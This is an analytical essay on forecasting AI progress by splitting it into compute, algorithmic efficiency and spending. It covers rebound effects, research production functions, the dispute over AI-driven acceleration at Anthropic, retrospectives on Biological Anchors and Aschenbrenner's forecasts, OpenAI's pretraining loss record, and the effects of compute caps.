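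### What rebound does to a forecast

If a forecaster extrapolates spending and efficiency separately, rebound causes errors only when one of the trends changes, because the spending trend already includes past rebound.

Suppose that compute has been growing 4× a year and efficiency 3×, and that efficiency growth then slows to 1.5×. A forecaster who leaves the compute trend alone will predict 6× yearly growth in effective compute. The two elasticities that fitted the past equally well now give very different answers, with chip prices constant and other demand growing as before:

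| | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in effective compute | Effective compute after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trends | 4× | 6× | 216× |
| η = 1.5 | 2.8× | 4.2× | 76× |
| η = 0.5 | 5.7× | 8.5× | 611× |

A range that treats errors in the forecasts of algorithmic progress and compute as independent will be too narrow if η is above 1, because slower algorithmic progress then also slows the growth of compute. If η is below 1, the range will be too wide, because developers make up for some of the lost efficiency by buying more chips.

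Faster efficiency growth is harder to forecast than slower growth because demand for chips may exceed supply. With η = 1.5, efficiency growth of 10× a year would make developers' demand for compute grow 7.3× a year, but the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown only about 3.3× a year. Chip prices would have to rise until developers wanted no more compute than manufacturers could supply. A forecast that allows for rebound therefore needs to include a limit on chip supply when efficiency growth speeds up, even if it can ignore that limit when efficiency growth slows down.

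## How much does algorithmic progress depend on research compute?

Researchers improve algorithms by testing ideas, and most tests involve training a model. A developer that buys more chips can use them for a larger final training run, which raises training compute, or for more experiments, which may raise algorithmic efficiency. Buying chips can therefore increase two of the factors in the usual decomposition. How much a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress depends on how well researchers could manage with fewer experiments.

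### A production function for research

A simple production function for research is

research output = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses these exponents to estimate how much AI assistance speeds up AI progress. Research output here means the useful research a company does in a month. Labour is measured in speed, so 4× labour means every employee does everything four times as fast, which is worth more than having four times as many employees.

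Doubling labour alone raises output by 46 per cent, doubling research compute alone raises it by 37 per cent, and doubling both doubles it. A company that lost half its research compute would need its researchers to work about 1.8 times as fast to keep output the same. The exponents are a guess, however, and Redwood Research also finds it somewhat plausible that they are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse. Halving research compute would cut output by 19 per cent if the compute exponent is 0.3 and by 38 per cent if it is 0.7.

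This formula assumes that faster researchers can always make up for missing compute. A more general one lets the elasticity of substitution, σ, vary. With equal weights,

research output = [½ · labour^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · compute^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, perhaps because good researchers can learn what they need from small tests. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra ideas mostly have to wait for chips. At σ = 0.5, no amount of extra labour can more than double research output if compute stays fixed. The first formula is the case where σ = 1.

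Research also has diminishing returns, because each idea can be found only once and the easy ones tend to be found first. GovAI gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which developers have already done. Suppose each unit of research output adds the same absolute amount to algorithmic efficiency. Constant research effort then produces slowing percentage growth, but if labour and research compute both grow 3× a year, efficiency can keep growing 3× a year too. The table shows what happens if research compute then stops growing while labour keeps growing 3× a year.

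| Labour and compute | First year | Second year | Third year | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 2.5× | 2.4× | 2.6× | 3× |
| σ = 1, equal weights | 2.5× | 2.0× | 1.9× | 1.7× |
| Perfect complements | 2.1× | 1.5× | 1.3× | 1× |

Efficiency grows by 2.1× to 2.5× in the first year under all three assumptions, so forecasters could learn little about which one is right from a short shortage of research compute. After three years, the gains are 16×, 9× and 4×, compared with 27× if research compute had kept growing.

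### How much compute have past innovations needed?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how many operations each took to develop and how fast the hardware was. Among innovations that needed significant resources, these requirements doubled every year. Yet about half of the 36 would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, eight perform about 10²³ a year, a thousandth of the compute in a 10²⁶-operation training run.

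Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The catalogue is good evidence that researchers can find many useful methods with little compute, but the half of the innovations that needed little compute may not account for half of the gain. A few methods, above all the transformer, seem to account for most past progress. The catalogue also includes only ideas that worked well enough for a developer to use, so it leaves out the compute researchers need to rule out the others.

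Companies' spending is also evidence, because a company that can easily substitute compute for labour will buy a lot more compute per researcher when chips get cheaper relative to salaries. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated that labour and compute are strong substitutes under their baseline model, but almost perfect complements (σ of about 0) under a version that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments.

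To see how this can happen, suppose operations become 3× cheaper relative to salaries and companies use 10× as many per researcher. The implied σ is about 2.1 (log 10 divided by log 3). But if a useful experiment also has to be 10× larger, each experiment costs 3.3× as much and each researcher runs as many as before. Measured in experiments, σ is 0, because the number per researcher didn't change when the price did.

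Barnett's results suggest that the truth is somewhere between these. The compute needed for the larger innovations doubled each year, while the compute used in frontier training runs grew about 5×, so the compute for useful experiments probably doesn't have to grow as fast as the compute for frontier training. Whitfill and Wu also had poor data on research compute and wages. They plan randomised trials to measure σ more directly, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the disagreement among experts calls for this kind of evidence.

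### Why did Anthropic's models start improving faster?

A dispute in November 2026 shows how much depends on the production function. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index to estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

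METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

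Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would mean for researchers. Training compute did not speed up, so algorithmic progress must have more than doubled. If algorithms normally supply two thirds of progress and compute one third, as Redwood Research assumes, then

2 = ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓

and algorithmic progress became 2.5 times as fast. Cotra then gave labour and experiment compute equal weight and assumed that AI had sped up only the labour. Under those assumptions, labour has to speed up by the square of the acceleration in algorithmic progress. Her range of 2 to 3 for algorithms therefore became 4 to 9 for labour, and about 10 after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12×.

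### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli argues that AI would also have given Anthropic a reason to buy more research compute. His argument uses the 0.55 and 0.45 exponents. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, one more unit of research compute adds

0.45 × (K × labour ÷ research compute)^0.55

to research output. A larger K makes each extra chip more valuable, because researchers have more ideas ready to test on it. If chips cost the same as before and research output is worth the same, the company should keep buying until research compute has also grown K times. Research output then rises by

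K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, AI's direct effect on labour accounts for 55 per cent of the increase and the extra compute for 45 per cent. If METR's 80 per cent is split in the same proportions, AI accounts for 44 per cent of the acceleration, research compute for 36 per cent and other causes for the remaining 20 per cent.

The factor by which AI must have multiplied researchers' productivity, K, also depends on whether research compute rose. Suppose algorithmic progress became 2.5 times as fast, and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the speedup in log terms. AI then sped up progress by a factor of 2.5^0.8, or about 2.1. This requires K to be about 3.8 if research compute did not rise, but only about 2.1 if it rose in proportion.

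The 44 per cent is AI's share of the total acceleration measured in logs. In ordinary units, that share would be 37 per cent if the labour speed-up came before the extra compute and 51 per cent if it came after.

### What if extra compute gets more expensive?

Tadepalli acknowledges that a constant marginal cost is probably unrealistic. Anthropic has to buy the extra chips in a tight market or take them away from training and serving customers, and either may get more costly as research uses more. If the marginal cost rises by the same factor with each doubling of research compute, the 0.55 and 0.45 exponents give these results:

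| Rise in marginal cost per doubling | Growth in research compute if K = 4 | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4× | 55 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 1.5× | 2.0× | 72 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 2× | 1.6× | 78 per cent | 62 per cent |
| 2.5× | 1.5× | 81 per cent | 64 per cent |

The joint effect combines AI assistance with the extra compute it made worth buying. Tadepalli points out that AI's share of this effect reaches 80 per cent only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5× with every doubling. But with these exponents, his headline claim that AI accounts for less than half of the whole acceleration holds only if marginal cost rises by less than about 15 per cent per doubling. The claim is more likely to hold if labour and compute are complements, because faster researchers then achieve less without extra chips.

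The calculation also assumes that Anthropic was willing to increase its total research spending. With a fixed research budget and staff, it would have had no money for the extra compute, however productive its researchers became. And if each further gain in research is worth less to the company than the last, it will stop buying chips sooner, just as it would if chips became more expensive.

Anthropic may also have needed time to adjust its research compute. AI's share of the joint effect would reach 80 per cent at constant cost only if the company had made less than a third of the formula's recommended adjustment, measured in logarithms. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe a year after the acceleration began, because AI companies constantly reconsider how to divide their chips.

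He also rejects a much larger exponent for labour. In this kind of production function, a company spending optimally divides its money between the inputs in proportion to their exponents. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute, so labour's exponent should be below 0.55 if anything. This is a reasonable check, but AI companies have grown so quickly that their spending may not be close to optimal.

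Interviews with Anthropic staff fit only part of his account. One researcher quoted in the post said they could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, suggesting that AI did lead to more experiments. Another was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". If research compute had grown as fast as productivity, each idea would have as much compute behind it as before, and compute should feel no scarcer. The complaint therefore suggests that research compute grew by less than K.

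METR saw no serious bottleneck in experiment compute over the next year. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can buy more, but it could also be because researchers can manage without more. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic could largely settle the factual question by publishing how much compute it used for research before and after October 2025. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate compute, and gives Anthropic's own allocation at one point in time. Testing Tadepalli's claim requires figures for at least two dates, along with an estimate of how much research compute would have grown anyway.

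### Should AI get the credit for compute bought because of it?

METR and Tadepalli might agree on all the facts and still report different shares. Suppose again that algorithmic progress became 2.5 times as fast, and that Tadepalli's assumptions are right. Three counterfactuals give these results:

| Situation | Speed of algorithmic progress | Log share of the acceleration removed |
|---|---|---|
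| What happened | 2.5× | 0 per cent |
| No AI assistance, so no extra compute | 1.2× | 80 per cent |
| AI assistance, but no extra compute | 1.8× | 36 per cent |
| Extra compute, but no AI assistance | 1.7× | 44 per cent |

METR's 80 per cent is the relevant figure for estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI assistance, since AI should then get credit for the extra compute too. To estimate what a limit on research compute would have done, the relevant figure is 36 per cent. Both figures include the effect of the extra compute. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have included that effect in AI's share. If so, much of the dispute is about what should get credit for it.

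AI assistance also needs chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the compute that runs experiments from the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and says a shortage of either could slow algorithmic progress. A limit on all research compute would therefore reduce K as well as the number of experiments, and the loss would be more than 36 per cent.

### Efficiency and capability

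A month before his reply to METR, Tadepalli published a model of AI research through GovAI that splits AI's contribution to research into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute, and it includes writing better code with the same amount of compute. In the model, the tasks are complements, so rapid progress on some can't fully make up for slow progress on the rest.

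Neither more AI labour nor AI that can do more tasks can sustain an explosion alone. With the model's central value of 0.61 for σ, automating half of the tasks can raise research output at most 5.9-fold, even with unlimited AI labour on those tasks, because people still have to do the other half. And if a company employs 1,000 researchers and its chips can do the work of another 1,000, its research output can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, no matter how many tasks AI can do.

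GovAI measures each part by its returns, and a software intelligence explosion requires both returns to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research inputs = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

capability returns = 3.45

The growth rates are yearly changes in the natural logarithm, so 0.92 means efficiency grows about 2.5× a year. The capability figure comes from how quickly AI systems have become able to do longer tasks. Explosions occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. In another 37 per cent, only the efficiency returns were too low for an explosion. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

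Whether an explosion happens in this model depends on the smaller of the two returns, so raising capability returns from 3.45 to 5 would not change the outcome if efficiency returns stayed below 1. In an ordinary product, by contrast, increasing any factor by 10 per cent raises the total by 10 per cent.

The model also uses a share of past growth as a counterfactual. GovAI takes an estimate that software supplied 46 per cent of the rapid growth in the length of task that AI can complete, and assumes that growth would continue at 46 per cent of the old rate if compute stopped growing. The true figure is lower if larger training runs helped researchers find the software improvements. The capability condition can tolerate a large error of this kind, since at the central values it fails only if the share is below about 13 per cent, but the efficiency condition can tolerate almost none.

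The model omits experiment compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges. It measures research inputs by staff numbers, which grow about 2.4× a year. If research compute belongs in the formula with an exponent of 0.45 and has been growing 3× a year, research inputs grow by 0.97 log units a year instead of 0.86, and efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.95.

With experiment compute fixed, doubling the supply of AI labour increases research output only 1.46×, which also raises the threshold for efficiency returns from 1 to about 1.8. GovAI lists central estimates of returns to software research that range from 0.83 to 1.26 for computer chess and computer vision, well below this threshold. The central estimate for language models is 1.89, barely above it, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

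## How have AI forecasts built from factors turned out?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report, known as Biological Anchors, was probably the most influential AI forecast of its time. Its central date, around 2050, now looks much too late. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s and asks what went wrong.

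### How Biological Anchors worked

Cotra compared the compute a developer would need with the compute a developer could afford. The first falls as algorithms improve, and the second rises as spending grows and hardware gets cheaper. Transformative AI becomes affordable when the two meet. If all the growth rates are constant, that takes

t = log(R ÷ C₀) ÷ log(s × p × a)

years, where R is the compute needed with 2020 algorithms, C₀ is the compute affordable in 2020, and s, p and a are the yearly multiples for spending, hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. The real model was more elaborate. It let growth rates change, and it gave R a wide range of possible values, so it produced a probability for each year instead of a single date.

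Nobody knew R, so Cotra estimated it from biology. Several of her "anchors" started from the computing power of a human brain and made different assumptions about how far ahead the AI had to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another added up the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She then took a weighted average.

### One growth rate did most of the damage

Alexander compares the growth rates that Cotra and Tom Davidson (who published a related model in 2023) assumed with later figures from Epoch AI. Both forecasters came close on spending and hardware prices. They didn't account for longer training runs, which added somewhat to compute, and they far underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, including 1.3× from algorithms, which leaves about 2.8× for physical compute. The table shows the total growth if these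 rates last ten years.

| | Forecast, per year | Later estimate, per year | Forecast, ten years | Later estimate, ten years | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8× | 3.6× | 27,000× | 370,000× | 14× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× | 14× | 59,000× | 4,300× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | 370,000× | 20 billion× | 54,000× |

(The rows don't multiply exactly because of rounding.) On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error.

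An error of 54,000× sounds fatal, but it matters less when converted into years. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3, which took about 10²³ operations, to human-level AI as roughly twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. The formula then gives:

| Growth rates used | Years needed |
|---|---|
| Both as forecast | 21.6 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 17.9 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 13.0 |
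| Both corrected | 11.7 |

Cotra's central date was later than the first row implies, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. Still, the table supports Alexander's claim that correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have brought the forecast close to current opinion. The later estimates are also uncertain. If efficiency has been growing 6× a year, the last row falls to 9 years.

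Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on OpenAI's AlexNet study, with its rate of 1.7× a year, then chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI, which nobody had yet built. Even the unadjusted 1.7×, combined with her other figures, would have given 18 years. The larger problem was that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, and measured progress tends to be much faster at the frontier.

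### Were the factors independent, and was the target right?

Treating the factors as independent seems to have caused less error in the central date. Spending kept rising and hardware and algorithms kept improving, so a forecaster with the right growth rates would have done well without knowing how the factors affected one another.

Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it treated the factors as independent and their growth rates as fixed. Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had objected that the model used single values for algorithmic efficiency and the fall in compute prices instead of ranges that change over time. Most of the errors also pushed the forecast in the same direction, so they did not cancel out as the errors in American energy forecasts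 once had.

The model also left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Davidson's version included this and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that the effect had barely begun, so it can't explain why the earlier forecast was late, though it may matter a lot from now on. In her November essay on Anthropic, Cotra still multiplies training compute by algorithmic gains, but she lets AI speed up the search for those gains. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

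It is harder to judge whether R was wrong, because there is no agreement that developers have reached the target. In the simple formula, a hundredfold increase in R adds 3.6 years at the forecast growth rates and 1.9 at the corrected ones, but opinions about R differed by far more than that. Some forecasters who accepted Cotra's other inputs preferred a much lower R and got a median of about 2030. By the later estimates, AI progress had covered about 6.7 of the twelve orders of magnitude by the end of 2026. If transformative AI arrived a year after that, R would have been about 20,000 times too high.

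A low requirement also explains part of a result that Alexander credits to growth rates alone. He reports that John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model in 2025 and got a date of 2030. Faster growth moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox's estimate that AI could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which put the target closer.

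### Would a better input have changed the answer?

Some readers of Alexander's review doubted that using 3× for algorithms would have changed the forecast. A forecaster who enters that number and gets an alarmingly early date may find reasons to adjust the other inputs until the answer sounds reasonable again. The forecaster could do this honestly, because every input in the model was a judgement.

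Cotra had only one study that measured what she wanted, so she was not free to pick any rate for algorithmic progress, but she had more freedom in the rest of her forecast. In 2022 she moved her central estimate earlier, to 2040, and gave about five reasons. None of them was simply that algorithms were improving faster, and she attributed the changes mostly to further thought and discussion, not to events.

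To keep a 30-year forecast unchanged while raising the algorithmic rate from 1.3× to 3×, R would have to rise by a factor of about 80 billion (2.3 for each year). That would be hard to defend as a single change. But the highest and lowest anchors differed by more than that, so new weights on the anchors, together with slower growth in spending, could have made up much of the increase without anyone noticing. I suspect nobody can settle what would have happened in 2020.

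 A forecaster can reduce the risk by writing down the inputs before calculating the date.

Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that the extreme ones hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancelled out and left an answer close to the most plausible one, a human brain learning tasks that last hours or days. Critics reply that this is not reassuring if the same way of thinking produced all of them. Over 90 per cent of the computation in the evolution anchor came from nematodes, which are tiny worms, and it is hard to see what their nervous systems have to do with the computation needed to train an AI. Averaging reduces noise when several estimates measure the same thing, but the anchors were more like rival theories, at most one of which could be right.

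Rough estimates of this kind work well when every input is roughly right. If five inputs are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the product is typically off by a factor of less than five. But a single input that is off by 4,300× dominates the error in the product, however carefully the forecaster chose the others.

The critics also dispute Alexander's view that AI progress stayed on the course Cotra described. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, had argued that some new approach would make her calculation irrelevant. Alexander answers that none has appeared, and that reasoning models, which spend extra compute working through a problem before answering, were too small a change to register on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. The critics think reasoning models were just the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Nine months after the review, OpenAI published evidence that gives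 the critics' side more support.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a simpler forecast in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He measured growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute, their product, was growing about tenfold a year. He expected it to grow by three to six orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about five. To this he added "unhobbling", his word for changes such as reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning that let a model use abilities it already has. He called it strikingly plausible that by 2027 AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher.

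His compute forecast held for the largest training runs but was too high for many of the best models. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual estimate. Grok 4, a little over two years later, took 5 × 10²⁶, which is 1.4 orders of magnitude more and slightly ahead of his trend. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶. That is under 0.7 orders of magnitude above GPT-4 after about three and a half years, when his trend implied 1.75.

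OpenAI's models also departed from the trend. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes very little growth in pretraining compute after GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used about ten times more than GPT-4, but OpenAI soon retired it. GPT-5 then beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Epoch AI explains that the later training stages had become a better use of compute, but scaling them up takes many experiments and specially made data. With rivals catching up, OpenAI did not have time for that work on a model as large as GPT-4.5.

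Efficiency must have made up some of the difference, but nobody knows how much. Over three and a half years, efficiency growth of 3× a year adds 1.7 orders of magnitude, and growth of 10× a year adds 3.5. Adding the 0.7 from compute gives a total between 2.4 and 4.2. Aschenbrenner's trend of one order of magnitude a year gives 3.5, which is within that range, so we can't tell from the published estimates whether his total was too high or too low.

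Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of what AI would be able to do has held up better than the count of orders of magnitude behind it. The forecast has another year to run, but Anthropic's staff already report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. The progress is largely due to unhobbling, the one part of the forecast he did not express as a growth rate.

### The same pretraining loss, different capabilities

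Cotra and Aschenbrenner both had to assume that a given amount of effective compute leads to a given level of capability. Figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 show that this link can be loose. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but very different scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

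A gain of 22 points is large. On Epoch AI's public version of the index, the record score rose by 36 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

The example also shows how much the growth of effective compute depends on the measure of performance. Between GPT-4o and o3, effective compute did not grow when measured by pretraining loss, but it grew about 160× when measured by capability, again assuming that each doubling is worth 3 points. A forecaster who combines an efficiency trend from studies of loss with a target from tests of capability is mixing the two measures.

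Loss is still informative, since a model that predicts text better gives the later stages more to work with. Kaplan describes it as a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. But the relation between loss and capability keeps shifting, which makes loss difficult for forecasters to use. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. He estimated that capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52 per cent as fast as the best scores in that group, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Roughly half of the progress would therefore not show up in the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models.

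### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models had not seen in training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to have a common measure on which to base safety standards.

Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains that a model's loss is the average, across all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities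 after another small drop, to losses of 0.68 to 0.70.

METR fitted two straight lines to 13 of the models. Cotra and Denain report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The first line covers an uneven history. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, was little better than GPT-4 by this measure. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining. This evidence favours Alexander's critics, because the quantity that Cotra's method was meant to track hardly improved at OpenAI over that period, while the company's models became far more capable.

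Part of the flat stretch could be an artefact of a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not allow for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model will have a loss of about 0.95 instead of 0.90. That could hide real progress in 2024, but it would not explain a fall that began in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

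### Would a forecast from factors have caught the break?

A forecaster who extrapolated factor trends in 2025 would have missed the faster fall in loss from 2026, because under the usual scaling law, steady growth in effective compute makes loss fall a little more slowly each year. For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast with the same scaling exponent, the logarithmic growth rate of effective compute has to be about 7.1 times as high. If effective compute for OpenAI's pretraining had been growing 12× a year before 2026, it would have to have grown more than 40 million× a year since, which is absurd. If it has grown 12× a year since 2026, it had been growing only about 1.4× a year before, which makes the earlier slow growth stranger than the later fast growth.

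gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that fits this. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use chips that it had not yet managed to put into a pretraining run. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition. gw does not claim that this is certainly right, but thinks anyone who proposes another cause should first rule it out.

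If gw is right, a factor forecast would have gotten the timing of progress wrong, though perhaps not the eventual level by much. Someone who assumed steady growth would have expected too much from OpenAI's pretraining in 2024 and 2025, and too little in 2026. To forecast the catch-up, they would have needed to know that OpenAI had the chips and the methods but could not yet combine them, which the public factor trends don't show. Raschka would still like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can split the 2026 improvement into compute and algorithms.

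Extrapolating the loss directly would have been no better. The old trend implied a fall of under 0.02 between February and November 2026, and the new one gives nearly 0.12. (Outsiders could not have tried this anyway, because OpenAI had kept the data secret.)

### Extrapolating capability directly

Direct extrapolation did better with capability scores, provided the forecaster started late enough. The best score on Epoch AI's index was about 127.6 in April 2024 and 154.0 in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A straight line through those two scores reaches 163 in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The forecaster would have needed no figures for spending, chips or algorithms, and no theory of how loss turns into capability.

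The same method would have failed two years earlier. Epoch AI finds that the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Someone who extended the older trend from that month would have predicted a score of about 146 for June 2026, which is 16 points too low, or about a year's progress at the newer rate.

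A factor forecast would not obviously have predicted that break either, since neither training compute nor the usual measures of algorithmic efficiency pointed to it. A forecaster needed to notice a new kind of training and guess how well it would work. Aschenbrenner did roughly this with unhobbling, although he could not quantify it.

Fitting a more complicated curve afterwards doesn't remove the problem either. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit used one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well but would give quite different forecasts a few years out.

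A trend that fits the whole industry well can still be a poor guide to one company. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the break in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's show no change until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled, and did so only once. Anthropic then overtook OpenAI, so the industry's best scores stayed on nearly the same line even though Anthropic's pace had doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration was just a late gain from reinforcement learning, whereas METR attributes most of it to AI assistance with research. The two explanations imply different futures, because the gain from reinforcement learning would happen only once, but AI assistance could keep growing as the models improve.

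## What can a factor split tell policymakers?

Governments that want to slow or track AI development usually start with compute, because chips are easier to count than ideas. A factor split can show them how fast compute has grown alongside the other factors. To predict what a limit on compute would do, they also need to know how algorithmic efficiency would respond.

Suppose again that an industry's training compute grows 4× a year and its algorithmic efficiency 3×, and that a government then freezes training compute. Efficiency might keep tripling each year. Its growth might slow to 1.5× a year if each doubling of compute had been adding half a doubling of efficiency. Or it might speed up to 4× a year if developers move people and money from larger runs into better algorithms.

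The table shows how much of the old pace of growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, would remain in each case.

| After the freeze | Yearly growth in efficiency | Log pace remaining | Years for effective compute to grow 1,728× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors independent | 3× | 44 per cent | 6.8 |
| Compute had been helping algorithms | 1.5× | 16 per cent | 18.4 |
| Developers move effort into algorithms | 4× | 56 per cent | 5.4 |

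Without the freeze, growth of 1,728× would take three years. The freeze therefore delays it by about 2.4, 3.8 or 15.4 years, depending on the case, although the record before the freeze is identical in all three.

### A forecast of slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build the response of algorithms into their forecast. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a person) that AI completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two equations:

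Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute developers use for experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, experiments produce better algorithms, where λ sets how much running more experiments helps and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the long run, the logarithmic growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E.

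If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute, the two equations combine into

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of total research compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from one per cent more effective compute. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

This dependence is stronger than in any row of the table above. In their model, the whole yearly tripling of efficiency comes from growth in experiments, so if all research compute stopped growing, the percentage growth rate would eventually fall to zero. Freezing only the size of final training runs would slow progress much less. Experiments could keep growing 4× a year, efficiency would still triple, and 44 per cent of the pace would remain, as if the factors were independent. A limit on the size of training runs and a limit on total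 compute are very different policies, though people often call both "compute caps".

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, as the press reported them in September 2025. These imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. That slowdown would delay AI reaching a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033 at a 50 per cent success rate, and by seven years at an 80 per cent success rate.

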